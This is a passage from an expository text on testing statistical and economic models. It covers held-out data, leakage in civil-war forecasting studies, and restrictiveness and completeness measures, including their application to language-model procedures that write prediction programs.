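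They reply that the marginal likelihood is a fair score only if the modeller chose the model and the prior before seeing the data. In practice, modellers inspect the fit, change a functional form or add a variable, and report a score for the final version alone. The score's penalty for flexibility then does not account for the earlier versions they tried, and neither do the penalties in AIC and BIC. Todd and Wolpin say that, in their experience, modellers often choose specifications this way because it is hard to foresee which will fit every important feature of the data.

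### Paying modellers for honest predictions

Schorfheide and Wolpin turn this reply into a formal model. A policy maker has run an experiment with one level of subsidy and wants to know what a higher level would do. Two modellers analyse the data, each with a different theory, and the policy maker rewards each according to how well their model performs. There are two possible arrangements:

- **No data withheld.** Each modeller sees everything and is paid according to the log marginal likelihood they report. A modeller can raise this score by loosening the theory's restrictions and centring the prior on the values that happen to fit best, so both do so.
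- **Some data withheld.** Each modeller sees part of the data and states a probability distribution for the treatment effect that the policy maker will calculate from the full sample. The payment is the logarithm of the probability density that the modeller gave to the actual result. Afterwards, the modellers receive all the data and re-estimate their models.

Under a logarithmic score, modellers maximise their expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a modeller believes there is a 70% chance that the effect exceeds five points. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3, or −0.61, whereas reporting 90% gives 0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1, or −0.76. A modeller who has tuned the model to the visible data expects a lower score, because the tuned model no longer expresses what the modeller believes about the withheld data. The withheld data still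 contribute to the parameter estimates through the final re-estimation.

Their numerical illustration has 1,000 households, half of which receive a subsidy of 2. The policy maker wants to predict the outcome under a subsidy of 4. Two theories each link the effect of the subsidy to the effect of a household characteristic, much as Todd and Wolpin linked subsidies to wages, but the characteristic differs between them. One of the two theories is true, with equal probability for each. Even an ideal Bayesian with all the data identifies the true theory only 68% of the time.

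When the modellers see all the data, the policy maker's prediction has an average squared error about 9.5 above the ideal Bayesian's. Withholding data reduces this excess substantially. The best arrangement withholds half the sample and gives the modellers only the treated group or only the control group. Giving them much less data makes their estimates too imprecise, and giving them much more leaves too little for a good test. Modellers who see some of both groups can estimate part of the treatment effect directly, so predicting it is a weaker test of their theories.

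The benefit comes from limiting the damage that tuning does to the estimates, not from choosing the right theory more often. When the modellers see all the data, their tuned models still rank in almost the same order as under the ideal analysis. With half the sample withheld, the policy maker picks the ideal analyst's choice only about 65% of the time. But when both modellers tune their models, they abandon the link between the subsidy and the household characteristic. They end up reporting little more than the simple difference between the treated and control groups, which the policy maker could have calculated without them.

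This result depends on one of the original theories being correct, so that loosening it can only make the predictions worse. If both were wrong, revising them after seeing the data might improve the predictions. Schorfheide and Wolpin also caution that the size of the benefit from withholding data depends on the numbers they chose. Their argument shows that withholding data can be worthwhile when modellers tune their models, but not that it always is.

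The arrangement also requires someone other than the modeller to control the data. Schorfheide and Wolpin knew of no policy maker who had used it. In the published examples, researchers who already had data on both groups chose to leave one out of the fitting, and readers have to trust that they did not revise the model after seeing how well it predicted the omitted group. By the same reasoning, Todd and Wolpin advise a researcher who can commit to a specification in advance to fit it to both groups, and one who expects to revise it to set one group aside until the revisions are finished.

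## Held-out tests on political records

Researchers who predict civil wars usually treat each country in each year as one observation, called a country-year, and estimate the probability that a war begins in it. They have no treatment group to hold out for testing, and they cannot rerun history to get a fresh sample. Wars began in only 116 of the 7,140 country-years in a dataset that Hegre and Sambanis published in 2006. These observations also depend on one another, because a country's income and politics change slowly and wars spread across borders.

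Most models in this field are statistical models of events, not of how individuals choose. The lessons about testing still apply to models of choice, because the usual model, logistic regression, has the same form as the logit rule for choices, and researchers fit it the same way. Records of real choices, such as votes or purchases over many years, also have the same problems of dependence and limited data as records of events.

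### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A model that never predicts war is right about 98.4% of the time on these data, so the share of correct predictions is useless as a score. Political scientists mostly use two other scores. One, the ROC area, is the chance that a randomly chosen onset gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen country-year without one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

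The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a model identifies war onsets. Precision is the share of flagged country-years in which a war began, and recall is the share of all onsets that the model flagged. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area is the average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing scores about the event rate, which is 0.016 here.

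The two scores can give very different impressions. A model that flags 80% of the onsets and 10% of the other country-years looks good on the ROC scale, but on these data it would produce 93 correct warnings and 702 false ones, a precision of 12%.

### Significant variables and poor forecasts

Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, examined two of the most influential models of civil war. James Fearon and David Laitin's model relates the onset of war to conditions such as poverty, a large population and mountainous terrain. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler's includes commodity exports, schooling and economic growth. Ward and his colleagues compared each variable's statistical significance with its contribution to prediction, and found that significance could be a very misleading guide to what helps predict war. According to Blair and Sambanis's summary of the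 study in *Forecasting Civil Wars* (2020), the forecasts from Fearon and Laitin's model were surprisingly inaccurate, and those from Collier and Hoeffler's were not much better.

A made-up example shows how a variable can be significant and still predict little. Suppose oil exporters account for 30% of the 7,140 country-years and have a 2.5% chance of a new war each year, compared with 1.25% elsewhere. If the observations were independent, the difference would be about 3.4 standard errors, which is highly significant. But a forecaster who flagged every oil exporter would miss more than half of the wars, and 97.5% of the warnings would be false. The ROC area would be 0.58.

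Oil can be dangerous even if it predicts war weakly, since in this example it doubles the risk. But a government could not use oil exports to tell where the next war will start. Radean and Beger (2025), in *Not so average after all*, take up the warning about policy based on significance and advise researchers to report a variable's effect for each country as well as the average.

Overfitting is probably not the main reason for the poor forecasts. Kindel (2016), in *Prediction and cross validation*, calls the problem overfitting, but also notes that the models predict strikingly badly on the data used to fit them, which an overfitted model would predict well. In Kindel's four-fold cross-validation, the ROC area was 0.81 for Collier and Hoeffler's model and 0.74 for Fearon and Laitin's, so both rank countries much better than chance. The variables seem to be useful for identifying countries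 at risk, but not for predicting when a war will begin.

In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) later tested Fearon and Laitin's model, whose data end in 1999, by using it to forecast war onsets from 2000 to 2009. They let each country's probability accumulate until a war began. For example, Nigeria's yearly probability was about 0.145, so the probability of at least one onset within five years was 1 − 0.855⁵, or 0.54.

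| Threshold for predicting a war | Onsets predicted, out of 33 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 256 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 508 |

Both successes at the highest threshold were in Nigeria, in 2004 and 2009, each in the fifth year of accumulation. Accumulating also inflates the number of false alarms, because a country that crosses the threshold but stays at peace counts as a new error every year.

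For the same reason, the claim that the model vastly overpredicts war is doubtful. Ward, Metternich and colleagues add up the accumulated probabilities for all ten years and get 81 predicted onsets, but this counts the same risk repeatedly. The probabilities for 2000, before accumulation, add up to about 2. At that rate, the model would predict roughly 20 onsets in a decade, fewer than the 33 that occurred.

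### From weak tests to strong ones

Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, arrange research practices by how heavily they rely on prediction:

1. The researcher fits a model and interprets its coefficients without testing any predictions.
2. The researcher checks predictions on the data used for fitting, or reports a measure such as R² or AIC.
3. The researcher tests a model based on theory on data that played no part in the fitting.
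4. The researcher lets an algorithm search for whatever model predicts unseen data best.

They judged that most political science stops at the first two steps. They searched political science journals since 2005 and found 283 articles that mentioned cross-validation or out-of-sample tests, compared with 3,151 that mentioned logistic regression. The last step relies most on prediction, but it tests a theory no more strictly than the third and carries more risk of overfitting the test data.

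The models predicted, for every ordered pair of countries, whether the first would start a conflict with the second in a given year from 1979 to 2001, using information from the previous one, five or ten years. Some models used only the network of past conflicts, including who had fought whom and which countries had enemies in common. Others used only standard explanatory variables, such as trade, alliances, distance and whether both countries were democracies. A third group used both. Each version was fitted with logistic regression and three machine learning algorithms.

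The best model used only five years of past conflicts. Adding the standard variables usually made predictions worse, which Cranmer and Desmarais attribute to overfitting. An algorithm that drops unhelpful variables regularly discarded joint democracy, trade dependence and defensive alliances, all prominent in theories of war.

This is a useful benchmark, but it does not refute those theories. A territorial dispute that lasts for decades causes both past and future conflicts, so adding data on the dispute may do little to improve a model that already includes past conflicts. The best score also came from comparing 36 combinations of variables, algorithms and time windows, and the uncertainty intervals for the algorithms overlapped.

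That score was an average precision, measured as a precision-recall area, of slightly over 0.07. Averaged over the levels of recall, about 7 in 100 of the pairs the model flagged went on to fight. Cranmer and Desmarais instead interpret the score as correctly predicting about 7% of conflicts. Conflicts occurred in well under 1% of pairs, so the model did at least seven times as well as guessing.

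Which kind of model did better also depended on the score. On ROC area, the models reached about 0.9 and the standard variables outperformed the conflict network, probably because distance and shared borders identify well the huge number of pairs that will almost certainly never fight. Identifying these pairs raises ROC area, while precision-recall area mostly reflects how well a model ranks the dangerous pairs.

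### When one cross-validation does two jobs

Political scientists use the term "cross-validation" in different ways. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018), in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, searched three leading journals for the term and found 42 articles published since 2010. Seventeen used cross-validation to tune a model and eleven to estimate a model's error on new data. Seven used the term for checking a new measure, such as a survey question, and two for checking whether regression coefficients were stable.

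Cross-validation can be used to tune a model or to estimate its error, but using a single round for both gives a biased score, which nested cross-validation avoids. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg count every choice that affects training as tuning, including down-sampling. When events are rare, researchers down-sample by discarding most of the non-events so that an algorithm does not learn to predict "no" every time.

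To show what can go wrong, they generated 2,000 observations in which 5% were events and none of the 90 predictors had any connection with the outcome. An honest evaluation should therefore find a ROC area of about 0.5 and a precision-recall area of about 0.05. They trained random forests on 1,500 observations, kept 500 for testing, and compared six procedures:

| Procedure | Reported performance |
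|---|---|
| Train on the 1,500 observations, score on the 500 | About right |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | About right |
| Divide into folds, then down-sample only the training folds | About right |
| Down-sample everything, then cross-validate | Too high |
| Down-sample and tune by cross-validation, then score the best model on its own training data | Much too high |
| Score that same model on the 500 held-out observations | About right |

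When researchers down-sample before dividing the data, half of the observations in each test fold are events. Random guessing then has a precision of 0.5, ten times what it would have on real data. The area under the ROC curve does not depend on how common events are, so balanced folds should not raise it. It rose in the experiment, but possibly by chance, since a training set of this size contains only about 75 events.

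The worst result came from scoring a model on its own training data. The experiments show that careless evaluation can make pure noise look predictable. None of the six procedures isolates the subtler bias from tuning that Cawley and Talbot measured, so the experiments don't show how much of the exaggeration comes from tuning alone.

### The dispute over civil war forecasts

Neunhoeffer and Sternberg then examined an influential 2016 article in *Political Analysis* by David Muchlinski and three colleagues. Muchlinski's team reported that a random forest predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, with a ROC area of 0.91, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for three leading regression models. They also reported that the forest correctly predicted nine of twenty onsets in new data, while the regressions predicted none.

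In their reanalysis, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg trained the random forest on data from 1945 to 1989 and tested it on data from 1990 to 2000. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.43 on the training data and 0.07 on the test data. They concluded that the original article had reported performance on the training data, and that the forest did not substantially improve the prediction of civil wars.

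Their second, more serious finding was that the posted code for the test on new data did not use the new data to make predictions. Instead, it drew 737 probabilities at random from the forest's predictions for the old data and paired them with outcomes in the new data.

Yu Wang found the same thing independently in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (2018), which also separated the cross-validated parts of the original analysis from the rest. The ROC area of 0.91 came from cross-validation, but the published curve had an area of 0.97 because it came from a forest trained and scored on all the data. The original article had claimed that the forest predicted nearly every onset, but under cross-validation it missed a substantial number. Wang still considered the forest's advantage over regression dramatic, and reported that two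 other algorithms did better, with ROC areas of 0.94.

Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018) replied in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* and accepted that two figures were wrong. They said they had run a real test on new data, but that a team member had posted the wrong files and later lost parts of the originals. They rebuilt the analysis from scratch, got similar results and stood by their findings. They also objected to dividing the data at 1989, because the end of the Cold War changed the global pattern of civil wars. For further support, they cited Wang's results and a 2017 study by Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood, which had also divided the data at 1989 and found that random forests did better.

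Kapoor and Narayanan undermined that support in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. They examined 12 studies of civil war prediction with available data and code and found errors in four. These were the only four that claimed complex algorithms beat logistic regression, and they included the 2016 article, Colaresi and Mahmood's study and Wang's.

The leak in these three studies came from missing data. Researchers often fill gaps in historical records with estimates based on the rest of the dataset. If they fill the gaps in the training and test data together, information can pass between the two. For example, if the method uses the outcome to estimate missing values, a missing income figure in a year when war broke out gets a value typical of war years, and the model can then use that value to "predict" the war. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps in both sets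 together, and the other two studies reused a dataset with the gaps already filled. The fourth study used predictors that were stand-ins for civil war itself.

After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex algorithms were no better than logistic regression in three of the studies. In Wang's study, their lead in area under the ROC curve fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The original claim is therefore wrong on the available evidence, regardless of what happened to the lost files.

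Writing as the journal's editor, Gill says in *Adventures in Replication* (2018) that staff had replicated the analysis in-house without finding the errors. Outside researchers found them only because the code and data were public.

### Dependence across time and borders

Even without these errors, random cross-validation is a weak test of a forecast. Brown and Langer point out in *Dealing with time in the quantitative study of conflict* that standard regressions on country-years assume independent observations, which these clearly are not. Random folds make the same assumption. If ten-fold cross-validation puts Mali in 1995 in the test fold, there is a 99% chance that Mali in 1994 or 1996, or both, is in the training data. The country's population, income and terrain are nearly the same in all three years, so a flexible algorithm can memorise them, as it can the repeated trips in a travel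 diary. It may also learn about 1995 from later events, which no forecaster could know.

Neighbouring countries cause a similar problem. If fighters or refugees cross a border, a war in one country helps predict war in the other, and a random split often puts one in the training data and the other in the test data. Block cross-validation holds out whole groups of related observations, as a split by person or by game does. Holding out all of Mali's years tests whether a model can predict wars in a country that wasn't in its training data, and holding out all of West Africa also removes most of Mali's neighbours. But neither split keeps later years out of the training data.

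For a claim about the future, the test has to run forward in time:

1. Fit the model to all data up to a certain year, including any tuning and filling of gaps.
2. Predict the following year from information available beforehand.
3. Record the score, add that year to the training data and repeat.

A low score on later data can reflect either overfitting or a real change over time, as in Stahl's split of early and late choices. Muchlinski and colleagues' objection to splitting the data at 1989 therefore has some merit, since a model could describe the Cold War perfectly and still fail afterwards. But a forecaster working in 1989 would have faced the same problem, and the change seems unlikely to explain most of the forest's decline. Wang reports a precision-recall area of 0.14 for the forest without dividing the data by period, so most of the drop from 0.43 to 0.07 appears without a break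 at 1989. However, the two analyses differ in other ways, and Wang's figure may be too high because of the leak.

Forward tests are also imprecise, because few wars begin in the test period. Blair and Sambanis reported that a model based on theories of how conflicts escalate forecast civil wars better than several alternatives, with a ROC area of 0.85. Their test data contained only 11 onsets. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that area and found that the model was not significantly better than the others.

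With so few onsets, even how the ROC curve is drawn matters. An ordinary curve rises in at most 11 steps, one for each onset, but Blair and Sambanis used a smoothed one. In *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021) found that the result depended entirely on this smoothing. When they used the ordinary curve and corrected other mistakes, several alternatives did better than the theory-based model.

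The strictest test is a forecast published before the events it predicts. A researcher who runs a forward test on old records already knows what happened and may choose variables accordingly. Ward, Metternich and colleagues warn of "second-order over-fitting", which results from reusing a test set, and recommend test data that did not exist when the researchers built the model.

*Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* tests forecasts that Håvard Hegre and colleagues had published against the conflicts that occurred from 2010 to 2018. The forecasts were reasonably accurate overall, and better for major wars than for low-level conflict, but they missed some important regional shifts. Much of this accuracy may come from wars that were already under way, since predicting that a war will continue is easier than predicting a new one.

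New test data for published forecasts accumulate only as fast as wars begin. At 33 onsets a decade, a researcher who needs 100 new onsets to distinguish two models will wait about 30 years. Forecasting by month instead of by year gives many more observations, but it doesn't increase the number of onsets.

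## Measuring whether a model could have fitted anything

More data reduce overfitting because random variation in the sample averages out. But they don't stop a very flexible model from fitting any stable pattern of behaviour. Such a model predicts held-out choices well once the sample is large, but it would have predicted the opposite choices just as well if people had made them, so its success is weak evidence about how people choose. The general form of quantal response equilibrium has this problem.

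### A theory of games that fits every outcome

In the general theory, each player adds a random shock to the expected payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest total. The logit rule follows if the shocks are independent draws from one particular distribution. Haile and colleagues proved what happens when a modeller relaxes this assumption only partly. Take any game with finitely many players and actions, and any choice probabilities that give every action some chance. There are always shocks with a mean of zero that make those probabilities an equilibrium, even if the shocks must satisfy one of these two conditions:

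- The shocks to a player's different actions are independent, though their distributions may differ.
- The shocks all have the same distribution, though they may be correlated.

Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating costs a player 5 if the other cooperates and 4 if the other defects, and logit noise cannot raise cooperation above one half. Suppose a modeller wants an equilibrium with 90% cooperation. A player who expects that rate earns 4.9 less on average by cooperating (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4). The modeller adds no shock to defection, and gives cooperation a shock of +5 with probability 0.9 and −45 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. Nine times in ten the shock outweighs the loss of 4.9 and the player cooperates, just as the other player expected. (The theory formally requires smooth distributions, but narrow bell curves around the two values can do the same job.)

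In the version with identical distributions, the shock to defection is a random number between −25 and 25, with all values equally likely. The shock to cooperation is 5 higher, except that a result above 25 wraps round to the bottom of the range, which makes it 45 lower. Both shocks then have the same distribution, but the shock to cooperation is the higher of the two in 90% of draws.

Without strong prior restrictions on the shocks, a good fit in a single game is therefore uninformative, no matter how many times people play that game. Holding out some of the plays would not help, because the rigged model predicts 90% cooperation, and 90% of the held-out players do cooperate.

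Haile and colleagues present this as a problem with testing the theory, not as a criticism of it. Nearly all applications have used independent shocks with a common distribution, usually the logit form. These assumptions do restrict behaviour, but how much depends on the game. In one three-action game that McKelvey and Palfrey analysed, logit players almost never take one of the actions once their precision passes a threshold. They can divide their choices between the other two in almost any way, as long as they choose the better one at least as often. If real players avoid the bad action, as many theories would predict, the logit form rules out little else. Haile and colleagues therefore advise researchers to simulate the full range of outcomes that a model allows in their game before interpreting a good fit.

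### Restrictions that make the theory testable

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replied by restricting the choice probabilities directly. Their "regular" version of the theory has four axioms:

- **Interiority:** every action has a positive probability.
- **Continuity:** probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change.
- **Responsiveness:** if the expected payoff of one action rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
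- **Monotonicity:** an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

Monotonicity excludes the rigged equilibrium, in which players mostly take the action with the lower payoff. It holds whenever swapping the action labels leaves the joint distribution of the shocks unchanged. This condition is weaker than requiring the shocks to be independent and identically distributed, because it allows them to be correlated.

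Some shocks that violate monotonicity do not look contrived. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, with normally distributed shocks whose variance is 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the other two. A person would then pick the worst option about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never. Goeree and colleagues put the worst option's share at about half, which would need a larger variance. They knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

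Their main example shows how much the axioms exclude. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row gets 9 for Up and Left, 1 for Down and Right, and −1 otherwise. Column gets −1 when Row wins and 1 when Row loses. Up is the better choice for Row if Column plays Left more than one-sixth of the time, and Left is the better choice for Column if Row plays Up less than half the time. Monotonicity holds for both players only when Row plays Up at least half the time and Column plays Left between one-sixth and one-half of the time. These outcomes make up one-sixth of all possible pairs of frequencies.

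A second game, in which Row's top prize is 0 instead of 9, narrows the possibilities further. Row must play Up at most half the time, and Column must play Left between one-half and two-thirds of the time, which leaves one-twelfth of the possible pairs. Only one in 72 of the joint outcomes of the two games would satisfy both predictions. The axioms also imply that Row plays Up more often as the top prize grows. Laboratory players do this, although in Nash equilibrium Row's behaviour would not change.

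However, a logit model with a separate precision for each player can fit any choice frequencies in the sixth of the first game's possible outcomes that the inequalities permit. A perfect fit by that model in that game alone shows only that the players' frequencies satisfy the inequalities.

Haile and colleagues also recommend testing across games, with limits on how the shocks may change from one game to the next. Suppose the modeller keeps the rigged shocks to cooperation and defection but raises the lone defector's payoff from 12 to 13. If more than half of players cooperated, a player would now give up more than 5 by cooperating, so nobody would do it. If fewer than half cooperated, 90% would want to cooperate. The equilibrium cooperation rate therefore falls from 90% to about 50%, a prediction that a second experiment could easily refute.

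Keeping the shocks fixed may be too strict if people make larger errors when the stakes are larger. A weaker assumption is that removing one action leaves the shocks to the remaining actions unchanged. Removing an action then cannot make any remaining action less likely, provided the expected payoffs of the remaining actions stay the same. These payoffs do stay the same for the first mover in a game where the second player sees the first move before replying. With three actions, an experimenter can test nine inequalities by running the full game and the three versions with one action removed.

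### Counting the outcomes a theory allows

The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a score in 1991 that uses the share of outcomes a theory permits. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, describes it as the hit rate minus the size of the predicted region:

predictive success = share of observations inside the region − share of possible outcomes inside the region

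If 80% of groups in the matching game with a top prize of 9 fell inside the sixth of possible outcomes that the regular theory permits, that theory would score 0.80 − 0.17 = 0.63. The unrestricted theory permits every outcome, so its hit rate is 1 and its score is 1 − 1 = 0.

This measure works for theories that predict a region of possible outcomes, but it cannot rank parametric models. A logit equilibrium with one precision parameter traces a curve through the square of possible frequencies, and a curve has no area. Prospect theory with three parameters traces a three-dimensional surface in the 25-dimensional space of possible valuations of 25 gambles. The second term is zero for every such model, even if its surface passes close to every possible set of answers. The hit rate doesn't distinguish the models either, because real answers almost never lie exactly on the surface.

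### Completeness and restrictiveness

Two newer measures use distances instead of volumes. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, compare a model's error on new data with that of a naive baseline and with the lowest error that any model could achieve from the same inputs:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

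When many people answer each question, the error from predicting its average answer is a good estimate of the lowest achievable error. Otherwise researchers estimate it with a flexible algorithm or, when people answer the same question more than once, from the consistency of their answers. Prospect theory was 92% complete in predicting how people value gambles, although its mean squared error of 68.43 looks large. Liang explains that if a model is nearly complete, a new formula with the same inputs cannot improve predictions much, so researchers need to measure something else, such as the wording of the question.

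Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, added a measure that needs no real answers. The modeller generates random patterns of behaviour from an eligible set, which contains every pattern that satisfies some basic conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less. The modeller then fits the model to each pattern. In the form that later work uses,

restrictiveness = average distance from the patterns to the fitted model / average distance from the patterns to the baseline

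A model that can fit every eligible pattern scores 0. A model that approximates them no better than the baseline scores 1.

Suppose two gambles each pay $10 or nothing, one with a 20% chance of winning and the other with an 80% chance. Their expected values, $2 and $8, are the baseline, and people value the gambles at $3.50 and $6 on average. One model adds the same amount, between -$2 and $2, to both expected values, which keeps the results between $0 and $10. A second moves both expected values towards or away from $5 by a common factor. A third sets each gamble's value separately.

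| Model | Parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness if the better gamble is never worth less | Restrictiveness if any answers are eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same shift for both | 1 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Common factor around $5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Separate value for each | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The baseline misses the average answers by $1.50 and $2, for a mean squared error of 3.125. The best common factor gives values of $3.75 and $6.25. Each is off by 25 cents, for a mean squared error of 0.0625, so the completeness is 1 − 0.0625/3.125, or 0.98. Differences between individuals add the same amount to every error and cancel out. If all pairs of values between $0 and $10 are equally likely, provided the better gamble is worth at least as much as the other, the average squared error is 7.33 for the baseline and 4.17 for the common-factor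 model. The restrictiveness is therefore 4.17/7.33, or 0.57.

The two one-parameter models rule out about the same amount of possible behavior, but only the common-factor model allows the choices people make. The last model in the table is fully complete, but it rules out nothing, so it would have fitted any data.

The eligible set can change the ranking, as the last column shows. If any pair of values is eligible, half of the random patterns assign a lower value to the better gamble. The common-factor model can at least assign $5 to both gambles, while the shift model keeps them $6 apart. A restrictiveness score is therefore meaningless without a description of the eligible set. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang compare choosing the eligible set to choosing which alternatives to consider when calculating the power of a statistical test.

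The baseline matters less when comparing models, because every model's distance is divided by the same number. With a flat $5 as the baseline, restrictiveness in the ordered case becomes 0.44 for the shift model and 0.50 for the common-factor model, so their ranking doesn't change. But the shift model's completeness falls from 0.02 to −0.88, because valuing both gambles at $5 predicts people's answers better than any shift does.

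Restrictiveness does not replace cross-validation, because it does not guard against overfitting. Cross-validation tends to favour more flexible models as data accumulate, whereas a model's restrictiveness does not depend on how much real data the researcher collects. The two kinds of evidence can also agree. In a study of 466 games with three actions per player, Fudenberg and colleagues found that a noisy level-1 model was more restrictive than a standard cognitive hierarchy model and also fitted real play better.

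### Prospect theory and two AI procedures

In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) extend restrictiveness to procedures whose possible outputs nobody can list, such as a language model that writes a prediction program. They test the whole procedure, including its prompt and computing budget. To measure restrictiveness, they generated 100 artificial rules for valuing gambles. Every valuation lay between the gamble's two prizes and never fell when a prize or the chance of the larger prize rose. Each procedure saw a rule's exact values for 100 gambles and then predicted the rule's values for 1,000 others.

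They measured completeness with ten-fold cross-validation on 4,459 real valuations of 25 gambles by 179 people. The baseline was again expected value. They used TabPFN's error in place of the lowest achievable error. TabPFN is a general-purpose prediction model pretrained on artificial tables of data.

| Model or procedure | Parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, full | 3 | 0.976 | 0.123 |
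| Prospect theory, one weighting parameter fixed | 2 | 0.976 | 0.584 |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Probability weighting only | 1 | 0.685 | 0.737 |
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.249 | 0.852 |
| TabPFN | n/a | 1 | 0.014 |
| Language model, one attempt | n/a | 0.988 | 0.328 |
| Language model, running code | n/a | 0.989 | 0.025 |

The full version of prospect theory uses the weighting function

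w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where γ sets the shape of the curve and δ raises or lowers it. Fixing δ at 1 leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. This makes the model nearly five times as restrictive and costs it almost nothing on the real answers, so δ mainly lets the model fit patterns that these people did not show. In Stahl's test, too, a weighting curve that leaves 0.5 unchanged forecast much better than a more adjustable one.

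The number of parameters is again a poor guide. Disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that disappoint them, has two parameters. It is less complete and less restrictive than the model with probability weighting alone, which has one.

The scores depend on how the artificial rules were generated, but the main comparisons still hold. With rules based on a different family of random functions, the full model scored 0.126 and the two-parameter version scored 0.498. The language model scored 0.266 with one attempt and still scored 0.025 when it could run code.

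### When AI writes the model

Both language-model procedures used Claude Sonnet 5.5, made by Anthropic, with the same description of the task. In one, the model wrote a program in a single attempt, with its reasoning at the lowest setting and no way to run code. In the other, it worked as an agent that could run code on the data for up to 20 rounds. The two procedures had nearly identical completeness, but the agent could approximate almost any eligible rule.

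The final equation does not show how flexible the procedure that produced it was. On the real answers, both the single-attempt procedure and the agent chose a rank-dependent utility formula in all ten folds, a familiar equation with few parameters and excellent held-out accuracy. On the artificial data, the single-attempt procedure used rank-dependent utility 92% of the time and the agent 10%. The agent used other formulas when the data followed other patterns. AIC and BIC cannot detect this flexibility because their complexity penalties count only the final equation's parameters.

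The agent's completeness of 0.989 is therefore weak evidence for rank-dependent utility, because the agent would have predicted almost any orderly set of valuations well. Its choice of formula seems more informative, since it always chose rank-dependent utility for the real answers but seldom for artificial data. The agreement across the ten folds adds little, however, because any two folds share most of their training data.

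Leakage through pretraining is a more serious problem. The 25 gambles come from an experiment published in 2010, and the data are public, so Fudenberg and colleagues caution that a language model's completeness may partly reflect exposure to those data during pretraining. This is less of a concern for the restrictiveness scores, because the artificial rules were new.

High restrictiveness is harder to interpret than low restrictiveness. A procedure must be flexible to approximate nearly every rule, but it may fail to do so because it searched badly. In the single-attempt procedure, 28 of the 100 programs used fixed numbers instead of estimating anything from the data. Their restrictiveness was 0.659, compared with 0.206 for the others. When the researchers let the model reason at length before its single attempt, the procedure's restrictiveness fell from 0.328 to 0.087 and its completeness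 stayed at 0.988. Much of the original gap between the procedures therefore came from how much the model reasoned before answering.

A prompt telling the AI that it was a data scientist and should use machine learning lowered the single-attempt procedure's restrictiveness to 0.138, again without changing its completeness. A researcher who lets AI write a model should therefore run the same procedure, with the same prompt and budget, on artificial data and report both restrictiveness and completeness.

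A model's measured restrictiveness can also depend on which predictions the researcher compares. In a second application, Fudenberg and colleagues simulated 200 systems of consumer demand for 24 products and fitted standard models to the market shares. A mixed logit approximated the shares better than an ordinary logit, with a restrictiveness of 0.140 against 0.183. But it was worse at approximating how a change in one product's price affects sales of the others (0.416 against 0.267), which a merger authority would ask about.

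### Scoring a theory at values from earlier studies

Completeness and restrictiveness both use a model's best-fitting parameters. But researchers who hold a theory usually also have a view about plausible values. Few economists would expect the weighting parameter in prospect theory to be 0.05, although the formula permits it. Einsiedler includes such views in the theory by giving it a probability distribution over its parameters, and then scores it without fitting anything to the evaluation data:

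probabilistic completeness = (baseline error − average error over parameter draws) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

In the example with two gambles, the best common factor is about 0.42. Suppose earlier studies suggest that 0.2 and 0.6 are equally likely. The squared errors at these values are 0.485 and 0.365, which average 0.425. The completeness is then 1 − 0.425/3.125, or 0.86, which is 88% of the 0.98 the theory reaches when the factor is fitted. Using earlier estimates instead of fitting the factor can never raise a theory's completeness. It lowers completeness when the estimates are wrong, and also when they are right on average but widely spread.

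Einsiedler took the distributions from a meta-analysis of earlier studies and applied them to valuations from the same 2010 experiment. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, expected utility 85% and disappointment aversion 3%. Nearly all of disappointment aversion's success therefore came from fitting its parameters to these particular people.

Expected utility's 85% is 85% of a small amount. If the fitted scores are close to those that Fudenberg, Gao and You found, prospect theory would keep a completeness of about 0.64, expected utility about 0.21 and disappointment aversion less than 0.01. Prospect theory would still predict much better than the other two before any fitting.

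These distributions also change how restrictive the theories are. Einsiedler splits restrictiveness into what the formula excludes and how far the parameter distribution concentrates the remaining predictions:

restrictiveness = 1 − (1 − formula part)(1 − parameter part)

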